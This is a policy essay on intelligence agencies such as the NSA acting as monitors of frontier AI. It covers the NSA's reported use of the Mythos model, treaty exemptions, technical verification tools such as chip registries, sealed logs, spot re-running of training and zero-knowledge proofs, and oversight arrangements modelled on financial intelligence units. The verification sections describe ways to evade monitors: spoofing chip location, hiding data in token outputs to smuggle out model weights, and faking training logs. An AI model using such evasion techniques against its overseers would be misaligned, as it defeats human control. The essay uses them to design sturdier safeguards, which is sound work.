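Intelligence services also find flaws in ordinary software. They can report a flaw to the maker, which protects everyone who installs the fix, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers.

In 2017 the White House published a charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which sets out how American agencies should decide whether to disclose a flaw in a product or keep it secret. An agency that finds an unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat, and other departments have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about disclosure, they negotiate, and then a board of about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is for spying. Each year it reconsiders the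 flaws that are still secret.

The NSA runs the secretariat of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether the US government discloses software flaws it finds, and is represented on the review board. Agreements with foreign partners or contractors can exempt a flaw from this process. In 2015 the agency stated that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but did not say whether it had used them before disclosing them. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but did not publish how many it kept.

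A single software flaw that an agency keeps secret for its own use can do a lot of damage. The NSA exploited one in Microsoft Windows for several years, using a tool known as EternalBlue, and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Many organisations still hadn't installed it in May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

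Agencies must decide more often whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, because AI models like Mythos find flaws far faster than people do. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a part in a new clearinghouse that finds flaws and decides which to repair first. The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention the 2017 process for making these decisions, or say whether an agency may hold back a flaw for its own use.

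### What the services want from frontier AI

Intelligence services had used simpler AI for years. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked a small company to map fentanyl trafficking using little more than public data. According to Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, the company's systems identified twice as many companies engaged in illicit activity as ordinary methods had. The article does not give the number of false accusations.

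The NSA wants AI mainly because it has too much material to read. David Imbordino, head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September that AI could let analysts "triage so much more" of what the agency collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Work that takes days or weeks could go much faster.

The NSA also wants AI for hacking. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview by April despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Only about 40 organisations had access to the model at the time. British intelligence got access through the AI Security Institute, a civilian government body. CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not yet have the model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

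In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set the model up, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026). Defense One recounts that officials later told the *New York Times* the agency was using Mythos to test American military defences and checking how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The agency also has a real defensive need for the model. Its chief said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026).

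Three days after signing the executive order, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and lets them develop their own AI where commercial products are inadequate. The NSA's director helps plan the agencies' computing power, protect AI companies from theft and write the standard methods for testing the government's AI.

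*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reads the order and the memorandum as a turn towards caution after a period of deregulation. That fits the order better than the memorandum. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads responsible for civil liberties, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls this "lip service". The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 rules, which had barred security agencies from certain uses of AI.

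### From early access to an advantage

An agency with both roles could benefit from its position in at least four ways. There is much better evidence that these opportunities exist than that anyone has exploited them.

| Possible conflict | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Early access gives the tester a new capability | The NSA had Mythos before the public did, and the order offers the government access to new models before other partners | That staff take models supplied for testing and use them for spying |
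| Withheld findings preserve an advantage | Officials decide which test results to share | That the NSA hides results because they help its hackers |
| Approval rewards useful suppliers | The NSA judges models from companies whose products it wants | That a helpful company gets an easier or faster verdict |
| The state's own models escape the rule | Agencies may build AI internally, and the voluntary framework is for outside developers | That a dangerous government model would get no independent test |

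The order calls for limits on how the government uses these models. Those limits could bar the NSA from spying with a test copy, but outsiders can't check whether they do while the framework is unpublished.

A company that wants to keep its government customers has a reason to give the NSA generous access when it asks to see a new model. The White House memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, including for testing, and has to report it only to two White House advisers.

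All this falls well short of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set. Nobody has shown that the NSA changed a verdict on a model to suit itself. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to the model in June, which would be strange if the NSA were running the system for its own benefit. The agency's reported requests to pause cryptographic research could serve the public, by keeping dangerous methods from China, or the agency, by keeping them for itself, and could easily do both.

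Investigators could compare the date when the NSA received each test copy with the date when its hackers first used the model. They could also compare waiting times for companies with and without NSA contracts. The records needed for both comparisons should exist, but they are probably classified.

### Exempting the enforcer

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty requires governments to protect privacy, provide oversight and offer remedies when AI violates someone's rights.

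Intelligence services can largely avoid the treaty on AI and human rights. A country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests, according to the text quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. Exempt security activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law, as the R Street Institute notes. So the European Court of Human Rights could still rule against a signatory's bulk surveillance under the European Convention on Human Rights. But the AI treaty gives victims nothing more to use, and it has no sanctions even for the activities it covers. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, pointed out that it would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, although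 Israel signed it.

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Governments plausibly defend such exemptions by saying they don't want to publish how they catch spies. That concern justifies secret inspections by inspectors with security clearance, but a full exemption goes much further.

A limit that exempts its enforcers can last for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members give them up and accept inspections. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea left. The non-nuclear members got concessions in return, including help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

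Whether a limit on AI should exempt the government's own agencies depends mostly on what the limit is for. If the aim is to keep hacking tools away from criminals, exempting the NSA makes some sense, just as a ban on carrying guns can exempt the police. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence that nobody can control, an exemption defeats the purpose, because a model that escapes from a government laboratory is no safer than one that escapes from a company.

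It would also be hard to persuade a rival state to accept an exemption for intelligence services. China would hardly agree to limit its own laboratories while the NSA kept training larger models in secret, and the United States would feel the same about China's Ministry of State Security. Domestic companies might accept an exemption because they have no choice, but a treaty between rivals would have to cover the intelligence services' own computers, which they least want anyone to see.

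### Does the police officer need to be a hacker?

The usual reply is that only people who use a technology understand it well enough to police it. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is the best evidence, because the NSA already understood an attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered. In the 1950s nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or its contractors, so an outside regulator would have had trouble hiring. VandeHei makes much the same argument for the NSA today.

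The argument is right about expertise, but expertise didn't determine how the agencies used their knowledge. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers identified the problem with the Detroit reactor, but the commission's chairman suppressed their report. The people who best understood the Dual_EC generator were promoting it, and two Microsoft employees without access to secret information explained the danger.

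Staff can also take their knowledge to a new agency, as they did when the NRC took over the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff. A civilian AI tester could borrow people from the NSA, provided their careers no longer depended on the NSA. Some would leave for AI companies, and the rest would gradually lose touch with the latest attacks, so the tester would still need the NSA's advice, much as NIST does.

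In December 2013 a review group that President Obama had appointed after the Snowden disclosures recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency, but he did not adopt the proposal. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying branches, arguing that they would learn from each other. Imbordino's directorate, which Defense One describes as doing both intelligence collection and cyberdefence, is a later result of that merger.

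## Technical limits on what a monitor can see

An intelligence service that wants advanced AI for itself is a less worrying monitor if it never gets a copy of the model. Engineers have been designing ways for a monitor to get a reliable answer to one narrow question, such as whether a training run exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations, without seeing the model or any customer's data. Software and wiring would keep these hidden, much as chemical inspectors let a factory cover its secret machinery.

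### Where the chips are

The simplest tool is a registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location. It shows the monitor how much computing power each owner has, but not how they use it. Owners could lie, so the monitor needs a way to check the entries.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the monitor pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip smuggled abroad would be hard to deliver in time. Data centres already swap out broken chips, about nine a year in every 2,000 at one American supercomputing centre, so the extra work would be small.

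Embassy staff would have to recognise fakes. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle equipment to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers while one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Another check estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Light travels roughly 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the message and reply together take 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

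A smuggler can delay a chip's replies to blur its location. If the monitor estimates distance from ordinary internet delays, an unusually fast private link can make a distant chip look closer. Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can answer from anywhere. Still, the location check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

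The chip industry has expressed more doubt about chip tracking in public than in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives responding "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions with him, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

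Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting smuggling. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of location checks. That version does not require the inspections to be random, so a smuggler could have time to prepare.

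These methods cannot find unregistered chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that governments could probably control declared sites even if the compute threshold fell. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

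### Sealed logs

A chip registry does not show what the chips are computing. A data centre's operator could log these computations, but the monitor would worry that the operator might edit the log, and the operator would be wary of letting the monitor read it.

A hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, helps with both problems. Changing one comma changes the code completely, and nobody can practically recover a long file from its code. The operator can therefore give the monitor hashes as the work happens and keep the files. If the operator later alters a file, it will no longer match its hash.

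*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send the monitor only the hashes. A passive optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the monitor, so the operator could confirm that it contained only hashes. The monitor could later pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility.

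The device is better at keeping the results of a secret training run inside the building than at detecting the run, but some information could still escape. A model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and making the answers exactly reproducible would largely prevent it.

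Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Re-running random parts of a training run

Training a model adjusts its weights in many small steps. To make a training run checkable, the operator divides it into segments and saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, at the start and end of each one. The operator also records which data each segment used, and gives the monitor hashes of the checkpoints and data records. The monitor then picks segments at random, repeats the training from each starting checkpoint and compares the result with the checkpoint saved at the end of that segment.

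Suppose a run has 100,000 segments and the operator has falsified 5,000 of them, or 5%. (These numbers are invented.) A single random check has a 95% chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 60 checks all miss it is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so the monitor has a 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 95%, chance of catching at least one falsified segment. It would have repeated fewer than one segment in a thousand. Smaller frauds need many more checks:

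| Share of segments falsified | Chance that 60 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The calculation depends on some strong assumptions:

- The operator cannot predict which segments the monitor will pick, and hands over the hashes before the draw.
- A falsified segment always fails when the monitor repeats it, and an honest one passes.
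- The operator has declared every training run.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind, which draws the segments using a random number generated only after the operator has committed to the hashes. The detection rates roughly matched the formula. But the networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, far fewer than any frontier model has, and the full system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the checker follows the rules, an assumption nobody should make about an intelligence service.

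The second assumption is also doubtful. Researchers have found ways to fake training logs that pass an earlier version of this test, with fewer resources than real training takes. Baker and colleagues think monitors would need extra tests to catch such fakes.

An undeclared run would not appear in the sample. To rule one out, the monitor has to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done. At the draft treaty's assumed rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for each H100, 1,000 of them can perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days. The operator would have to account for at least 61% of the chips' time to show that it had not secretly exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Over a year it would have to account for 97%, because a smaller share of the chips' time would be enough to reach that total.

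A monitor that re-ran even one segment of training on its own computers would also have a copy of the whole model, because every checkpoint contains it.

### A room that releases only the result

Baker and colleagues suggest doing such checks in a "trusted cluster", a small computing facility that both sides help to secure. The monitor supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The operator guards the outside of the room and can block radio signals, inspect whatever leaves through the cables and search staff for storage devices.

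The answer might be only "pass" or "fail", which is one bit. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from a few such answers. But facts about people take far fewer bits. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one person among a million, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

Confidential computing is meant to let two sides run a program on a chip without revealing their data to each other. Both sides can read the program in advance and then send it encrypted data. The hardware is supposed to run exactly that program and sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation. The main concern is the security of the chips, since Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's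 versions of this and related technology in 2024.

*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Nvidia has published documentation for confidential computing on its H100 and B200 chips, but that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers the feature through its ordinary model service. It estimates that if confidential computing were required, companies could comply within two to three years.

A secure room of this kind could remove part of the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency could run its classified benchmark on an unreleased model and see the score without holding the weights, and the developer would not see the benchmark. But the score alone would probably not reveal things that a skilled tester would notice by working with the model for several days. The room also would not affect models like Mythos that the NSA already has for its own operations.

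### Proofs without the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The operator first publishes a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights, so the operator cannot swap them later. It then computes a proof that, for example, this model gave a certain answer. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, without needing a secure room or having to trust the operator's chips.

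Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training ceiling in 12 days. If the same ratio applied, proving that run on the same chips would take more than 30 years.

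*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving how a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and this time does not grow with the length of training. An auditor could use the method to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the developer kept to a compute limit, because the proof does not show how much computation went into the model.

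Other systems do prove how a model was trained, at least for fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one that keeps the training examples hidden and reveals only fingerprints, budgets and whether the developer followed an agreed policy. An operator could still carry out a forbidden run outside the system.

### How soon could monitors use these tools?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature. A meter inside each chip that counts operations would measure compute use fairly directly. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough chips had one.

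The table compares the tools. Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, assuming political will like that in the United States after the September 2001 attacks. They had low confidence in most of these estimates.

| Tool | What goes in | What the monitor learns | What stays hidden | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and location checks | Serial numbers, owners and signed replies from chips | Who owns how many chips, and roughly where they are | What the chips compute | About a year, per Avellar and Grunewald; two to four years for location checks, per Scher and Thiergart |
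| Sealed logs | Hashes of a data centre's traffic | Whether data produced later matches the original traffic | The traffic itself | A design, with no device built |
| Random re-running | Checkpoints, data and settings | Whether the chosen segments happened as declared | Segments the monitor did not choose; the model only if a secure facility does the work | One to five years, per Scher and Thiergart |
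| Secure facility | The model and the monitor's test | The agreed result | The model from the monitor, and the test from the developer | One to six years, per Scher and Thiergart |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A fingerprint of the model and a proof | Whether a stated claim is true | Weights and private data | Works for some smaller models, but costs far too much for frontier training |

A government that wanted to start next year could build the registry and send inspectors. It would probably have to give inspectors more access than the later tools would require, so the risk to privacy would be greatest in the early years.

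### Logging the monitor's own searches

Hashes can also make it harder for a monitor to hide what its staff do. Suppose the registry's software will not run a search until it has recorded who is searching, why, and who approved it. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone deletes or edits one, the hashes no longer match. If an overseer receives the latest hash every evening, the overseer can tell if the agency later rewrites that day's log.

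*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a related system for a private AI service. Before the service sends its provider a report about a user, it must declare the report in a log that the user can read. In a test, the reports sent matched the declarations. Since a monitoring agency could hardly show its searches to the suspects, it could show them to an overseer instead.

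Such a log is useful only if staff can't reach the data through an unlogged tool, such as the FBI's filtering tool for Section 702. Overseers would need engineers who could look for unlogged routes, and should also run some searches themselves to check whether the log records them.

Random audits of searches would help, but less than they do with training runs. If 1% of searches were improper, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but the auditor would still have to recognise it. Repeating a falsified training segment should expose the falsification, whereas an improper search with a plausible written reason looks much like a proper one.

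Reading some data should require permission from several institutions. A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 makes this possible by splitting an encryption key among them. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each institution holds a different point on the line. Any two institutions can combine their points to find the line and thus the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key. By using a curve instead of a line, designers can require the cooperation of any three of five institutions. This offers no protection if one person can replace the leaders of three of the five, which a president could probably do after *Trump v. Slaughter* if all five institutions were in the executive branch.

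The agency could also encrypt each month's records with a separate key and automatically destroy the key after, say, a year. The records would be unreadable after that, except for any copies that staff had already exported. The log should therefore record exports, and the agency should keep it much longer than the data, because it may be the only evidence of misuse. A safer approach is to leave the data with the operator, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, so that the monitor holds only hashes.

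### Ways around the limits

Monitoring equipment could contain a hidden transmitter, as the camera relays in Iraq apparently did. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, open designs, scan the devices, and take some apart at random. Complex chips are harder to check. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for checking them, which found no single technique good enough against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might alter the materials in a few transistors, which a software update could not fix.

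Software updates also carry a risk, because whoever controls them can change what a device looks for. Scher and Thiergart like the FlexHEG, a proposed processor for AI chips, partly because its policy goals "do not need to be decided in advance". That would help negotiators who had not settled on a limit, but it also means that a device installed to count operations could later start checking what people were training their models to do. Some versions could also switch chips off.

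Many chips already have a feature that restricts them to approved system software. The manufacturer usually approves the software, though it could transfer that power to a monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before a device enforces a rule. Governments should apply the same requirement to updates, and let each party's engineers read the code first.

Espionage bypasses these limits. The NSA might receive only a "pass" from a Chinese laboratory through the treaty's equipment while its hackers copied the model another way. Undeclared sites would have no monitoring equipment, so states would keep spying to find them and would be unlikely to ignore whatever else they found.

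The technical limits would still be worth having. Most of the monitored companies and customers would have declared their computing, and ordinary monitoring staff would have far less of their data to browse or steal.

### What the law must still do

Legislators would need to write the narrow question into law, including the compute limit, the form of the answer and who may change either. They should treat a software update that widens the question as a new surveillance power that needs independent approval, because otherwise an engineer could make a change that would normally require a vote.

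The law should also bar the monitor from using its other powers to obtain information that the monitoring equipment does not reveal. Within the United States, Congress could require a court order before any agency obtained a monitored company's model weights or customer data. This would do little to reassure a foreign laboratory, because no inspector from China could check whether the NSA was complying.

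Companies would need a way to contest mistakes. At the 4.4% error rate that Nguyen and colleagues found in their worst case, a monitor checking 50 honest runs would raise about two false alarms on average. The operator should get a second test, and a hearing before officials seize any chips.

Someone also has to act on what the logs reveal. A tamper-evident log might have shown Judge Walton much sooner that the NSA was misusing its alert list of phone numbers, but he would still have had to decide whether to stop the programme.

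## Dividing the work of monitoring among separate institutions

Sealed rooms and hashes can limit what a monitor sees, but somebody still has to decide which suspicions justify a search and which sites have broken the rules. An intelligence service could make those decisions itself, or it could only collect information and leave them to a civilian regulator or an international body.

Banking has used this kind of division for about thirty years. A bank that notices a suspicious payment usually reports it to a financial intelligence unit, an office that analyses such reports and passes the serious ones to investigators. The Egmont Group, the units' international association, has 182 members.

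### A buffer between banks and the police

A bank rarely has hard evidence that a customer's odd transfer is a crime. An IMF handbook explains that banks therefore hesitate to go straight to the police, who might turn a mistaken suspicion into an accusation. Many countries place the financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports, outside the police as a "buffer". Its analysts pass a case on only if they can substantiate the suspicion. Other countries place the unit inside the police or the judiciary, or use a hybrid, according to the Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units*.

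Analysts can see connections that no single bank can. In France, bribes to a mayor looked like ordinary funding for local sports organisations until the unit linked several accounts and beneficiaries. *Connecting the Dots* (Freigang, Marinoni and Subramaniam, 2026) describes this case in a comparison of 20 countries for the campaign group Transparency International.

Under the international standard in CFATF's *Recommendation 29*, a financial intelligence unit should share its findings selectively. If the police ask for information, the unit decides whether to provide it. A unit housed in a larger agency must keep its core functions distinct from that agency's.

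The American unit, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), is much less of a buffer. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it sent about 540 analytical reports that year, while other agencies searched its data 63.9 million times. Direct search access is open to 464 law-enforcement, regulatory and national-security agencies.

Some agencies also hold their own copies. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that by 2019 FinCEN had given bulk copies to 11 agencies, which opened them to about 35,000 users. FinCEN had no record of why it began sharing the copies and had not rechecked whether the agencies still needed them. It accepted the auditors' recommendations and now plans to reassess access every five years.

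### More than 28 million reports a year

Banks and other filers sent FinCEN more than 28.7 million reports in the 2025 financial year, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system. Only 4.8 million of these were reports of suspicious activity, while 21.5 million recorded that a customer had used more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

The Treasury set that $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditor, GAO, calculates that the adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that adjusting it would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. From 2014 to 2023, law-enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of that period's cash reports through FinCEN's portal. GAO did not examine use by intelligence agencies. It also found that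 FinCEN does not track what agencies do with downloaded data, although the agencies must keep their own logs.

The reach of a fixed limit on AI chips could grow in the same way. If chips keep getting faster, a small office may eventually own as much computing power as sixteen H100s without doing anything unusual.

The reports are still useful. Financial intelligence helped Chilean investigators trace one police officer's unexplained spending to a wider corruption scheme, and the case led to more than 100 convictions. In the United States, 11.7% of the criminal investigations the tax authority opened in 2025 began with a report to FinCEN. Its investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, so the reports seem to help more with existing cases than with finding new ones.

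Freigang and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Investigators used up to 97% of the intelligence they had requested from a unit, but in some places as little as 3% of what the unit sent unprompted. One reason is the number of reports that units receive. Brazil's unit received more than 24,000 reports per employee in 2024, and its analysts had fully reviewed only 4.8% of reports in 2022. Units in at least 14 of the 20 countries complained of poor reports, including defensive ones that banks file mainly to protect themselves. A cloud-computing company facing a large fine for missing a forbidden training run would probably file defensively too.

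The United States has begun to collect less financial information. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently stopped requiring American companies to report who really owns them, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In November it dropped a plan to collect details of cross-border transfers much smaller than those already covered, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported. These changes spare many innocent people from monitoring, but they can also hinder investigators. Freigang and colleagues argue that an earlier narrowing of the ownership rules had already weakened an important tool for tracing corruption.

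### One tip, three arrangements

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose. A technician reports that he has installed cooling equipment for about 400 H100 chips in an undeclared warehouse in Ohio. The owner will say that the machines mine bitcoin and cannot train AI models. If the technician is right, the authorities have about 29 days to confirm it before the chips could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

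An intelligence service that both collects evidence and decides what it shows can start investigating a suspected warehouse within hours. Its analysts look at satellite heat images and search the data they already hold. They need a court's approval to intercept the owner's calls inside the United States, but the director can decide without court approval that the warehouse is a hidden data centre. The owner may first hear about that decision when agents arrive. The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 is the closest existing example, though the agency cannot raid anyone under the order.

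With a civilian regulator, the service sends a short summary of the tip to a reception office modelled on a financial intelligence unit. The office asks the electricity company for the site's power records and customs for its import records. If these records don't dispel the suspicion, the regulator asks a judge for an inspection warrant. Its inspectors then look at the machines and can easily tell bitcoin miners from H100s. The regulator cannot find a violation on the service's word alone. The whole process might take two weeks.

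In the international version, suppose the technician contacts the treaty body and China adds a satellite picture. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a division of the body would consolidate this information. The United States would have five days to explain the warehouse, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council called for an inspection. The whole process could take little more than a week. But the United States could use its veto, and China would then learn nothing more.

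| | Intelligence service decides | Civilian regulator decides | International body decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves surveillance | The service's own officials, plus a court for interception inside the country | A court | Each state under its own law, while the Council approves inspections |
| What officials may collect | Anything the service's general powers allow | Power, customs and chip records for this site, and communications only with specific evidence | Tips from member states and what inspectors record at the site |
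| Who decides on a violation | The service's director | The regulator's board | The Executive Council |
| Who hears an appeal | Possibly nobody, unless a binding order lets the owner sue | A tribunal whose judges can see the secret evidence | Governments, through the treaty's dispute process |
| What the public learns | Perhaps nothing | The decision, with secrets removed | Whatever the Council agrees to publish |

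The service is the fastest of the three and the best at protecting a source. Protection matters to the technician because so few people installed the cooling that the owner could probably guess his name from a detailed allegation. A regulator can protect him if the summary leaves out how the service got the information. An international body is the most likely to leak the tip because it shares it with more governments.

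An intelligence service's advantage in expertise is less clear in monitoring AI development than in code-breaking. Identifying a data centre takes people who understand chips, cooling and electricity bills, and a civilian regulator could hire them.

The service's main weakness is its lack of independence, especially if it wants advanced AI for its own operations. A regulator has no hackers of its own who would want the technology, though the president could probably dismiss its leaders. The international body would be independent of most governments but not of the two that matter most. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Council's members pay for the body and can recall its Director-General.

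Misuse is also harder when two institutions have to cooperate in it. A president who wanted to raid a political opponent's company would need the service to invent a suspicion, the regulator to accept it and a judge to sign the warrant. Internationally, a government could send false tips to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratory.

The regulator seems the best choice for monitoring a warehouse inside the country, provided that it cannot order new spying on its own. Otherwise it could become another agency that uses the intelligence service's secret powers, as the federal drugs bureau did in the 1960s and 1970s. Disputes between states still require an international body, since China would not accept an American regulator's word about an American site. The regulator could also be captured, as happened in nuclear safety after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

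### Nine guilty sites among 109

A tip concerns a particular building, but most monitoring would probably begin by screening large numbers of sites. Even when a screen is fairly accurate, most of the people it flags can be innocent.

In a hypothetical case, 10 of 10,000 sites are breaking the rules, and a screening system catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. It flags 9 violators and about 100 innocent sites, so only about 8% of the roughly 109 flagged sites are breaking the rules.

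A second check with the same accuracy improves matters a great deal, if its errors are independent of the first:

| | Violators | Innocent sites | Chance that a site in this group is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged once | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| Flagged twice | About 8 | About 1 | 89% |

The price is that almost two of the ten violators now escape instead of one.

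Sources of evidence that seem independent can share the same error. Heat images and electricity records both measure power use, so a bitcoin mine would look like a data centre in both, though it might not in customs records.

Courts don't put a number on probable cause, but one chance in twelve would probably fall short. A single flag should therefore justify only an inexpensive and unintrusive step, such as asking for power records. A second flag from a different kind of evidence could support an inspection warrant. Interception should need specific evidence about the people involved, because reading an innocent owner's messages harms him far more than reading his electricity bill.

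If all 109 flagged sites were in one country and inspectors used the draft treaty's yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections on sites chosen at random, they would find fewer than two violators on average. The second check would leave only about nine sites, and the inspectors could visit all of them.

The result also depends on how many violators there are, which nobody would know in advance. With 100 violators instead of 10, nearly half of the flagged sites would be actual violators. Officials who expected widespread cheating might trust the screen too much.

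About 100 innocent owners would need redress after each screening. Monthly screening with random errors would produce about 1,200 false alarms a year. If the errors had a cause, such as bitcoin mining, the same hundred owners could face the same questions every month. They need a way to prove their case once and have the monitors record it, and compensation if an inspection shuts down their business. Other agencies that received the flag must also correct their records, which is difficult if they hold bulk copies.

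### Terms for a monitoring law

Congress would need to settle these matters before the monitors started work, because each agency that gets access has a reason to defend it later. The numbers below are suggestions:

- The law should list the permitted purposes and state that the list is complete. Two might be enough: finding undeclared chips and checking declared training runs. Tax, immigration and ordinary criminal inquiries would need a new statute, with a narrow exception for an immediate threat to life.
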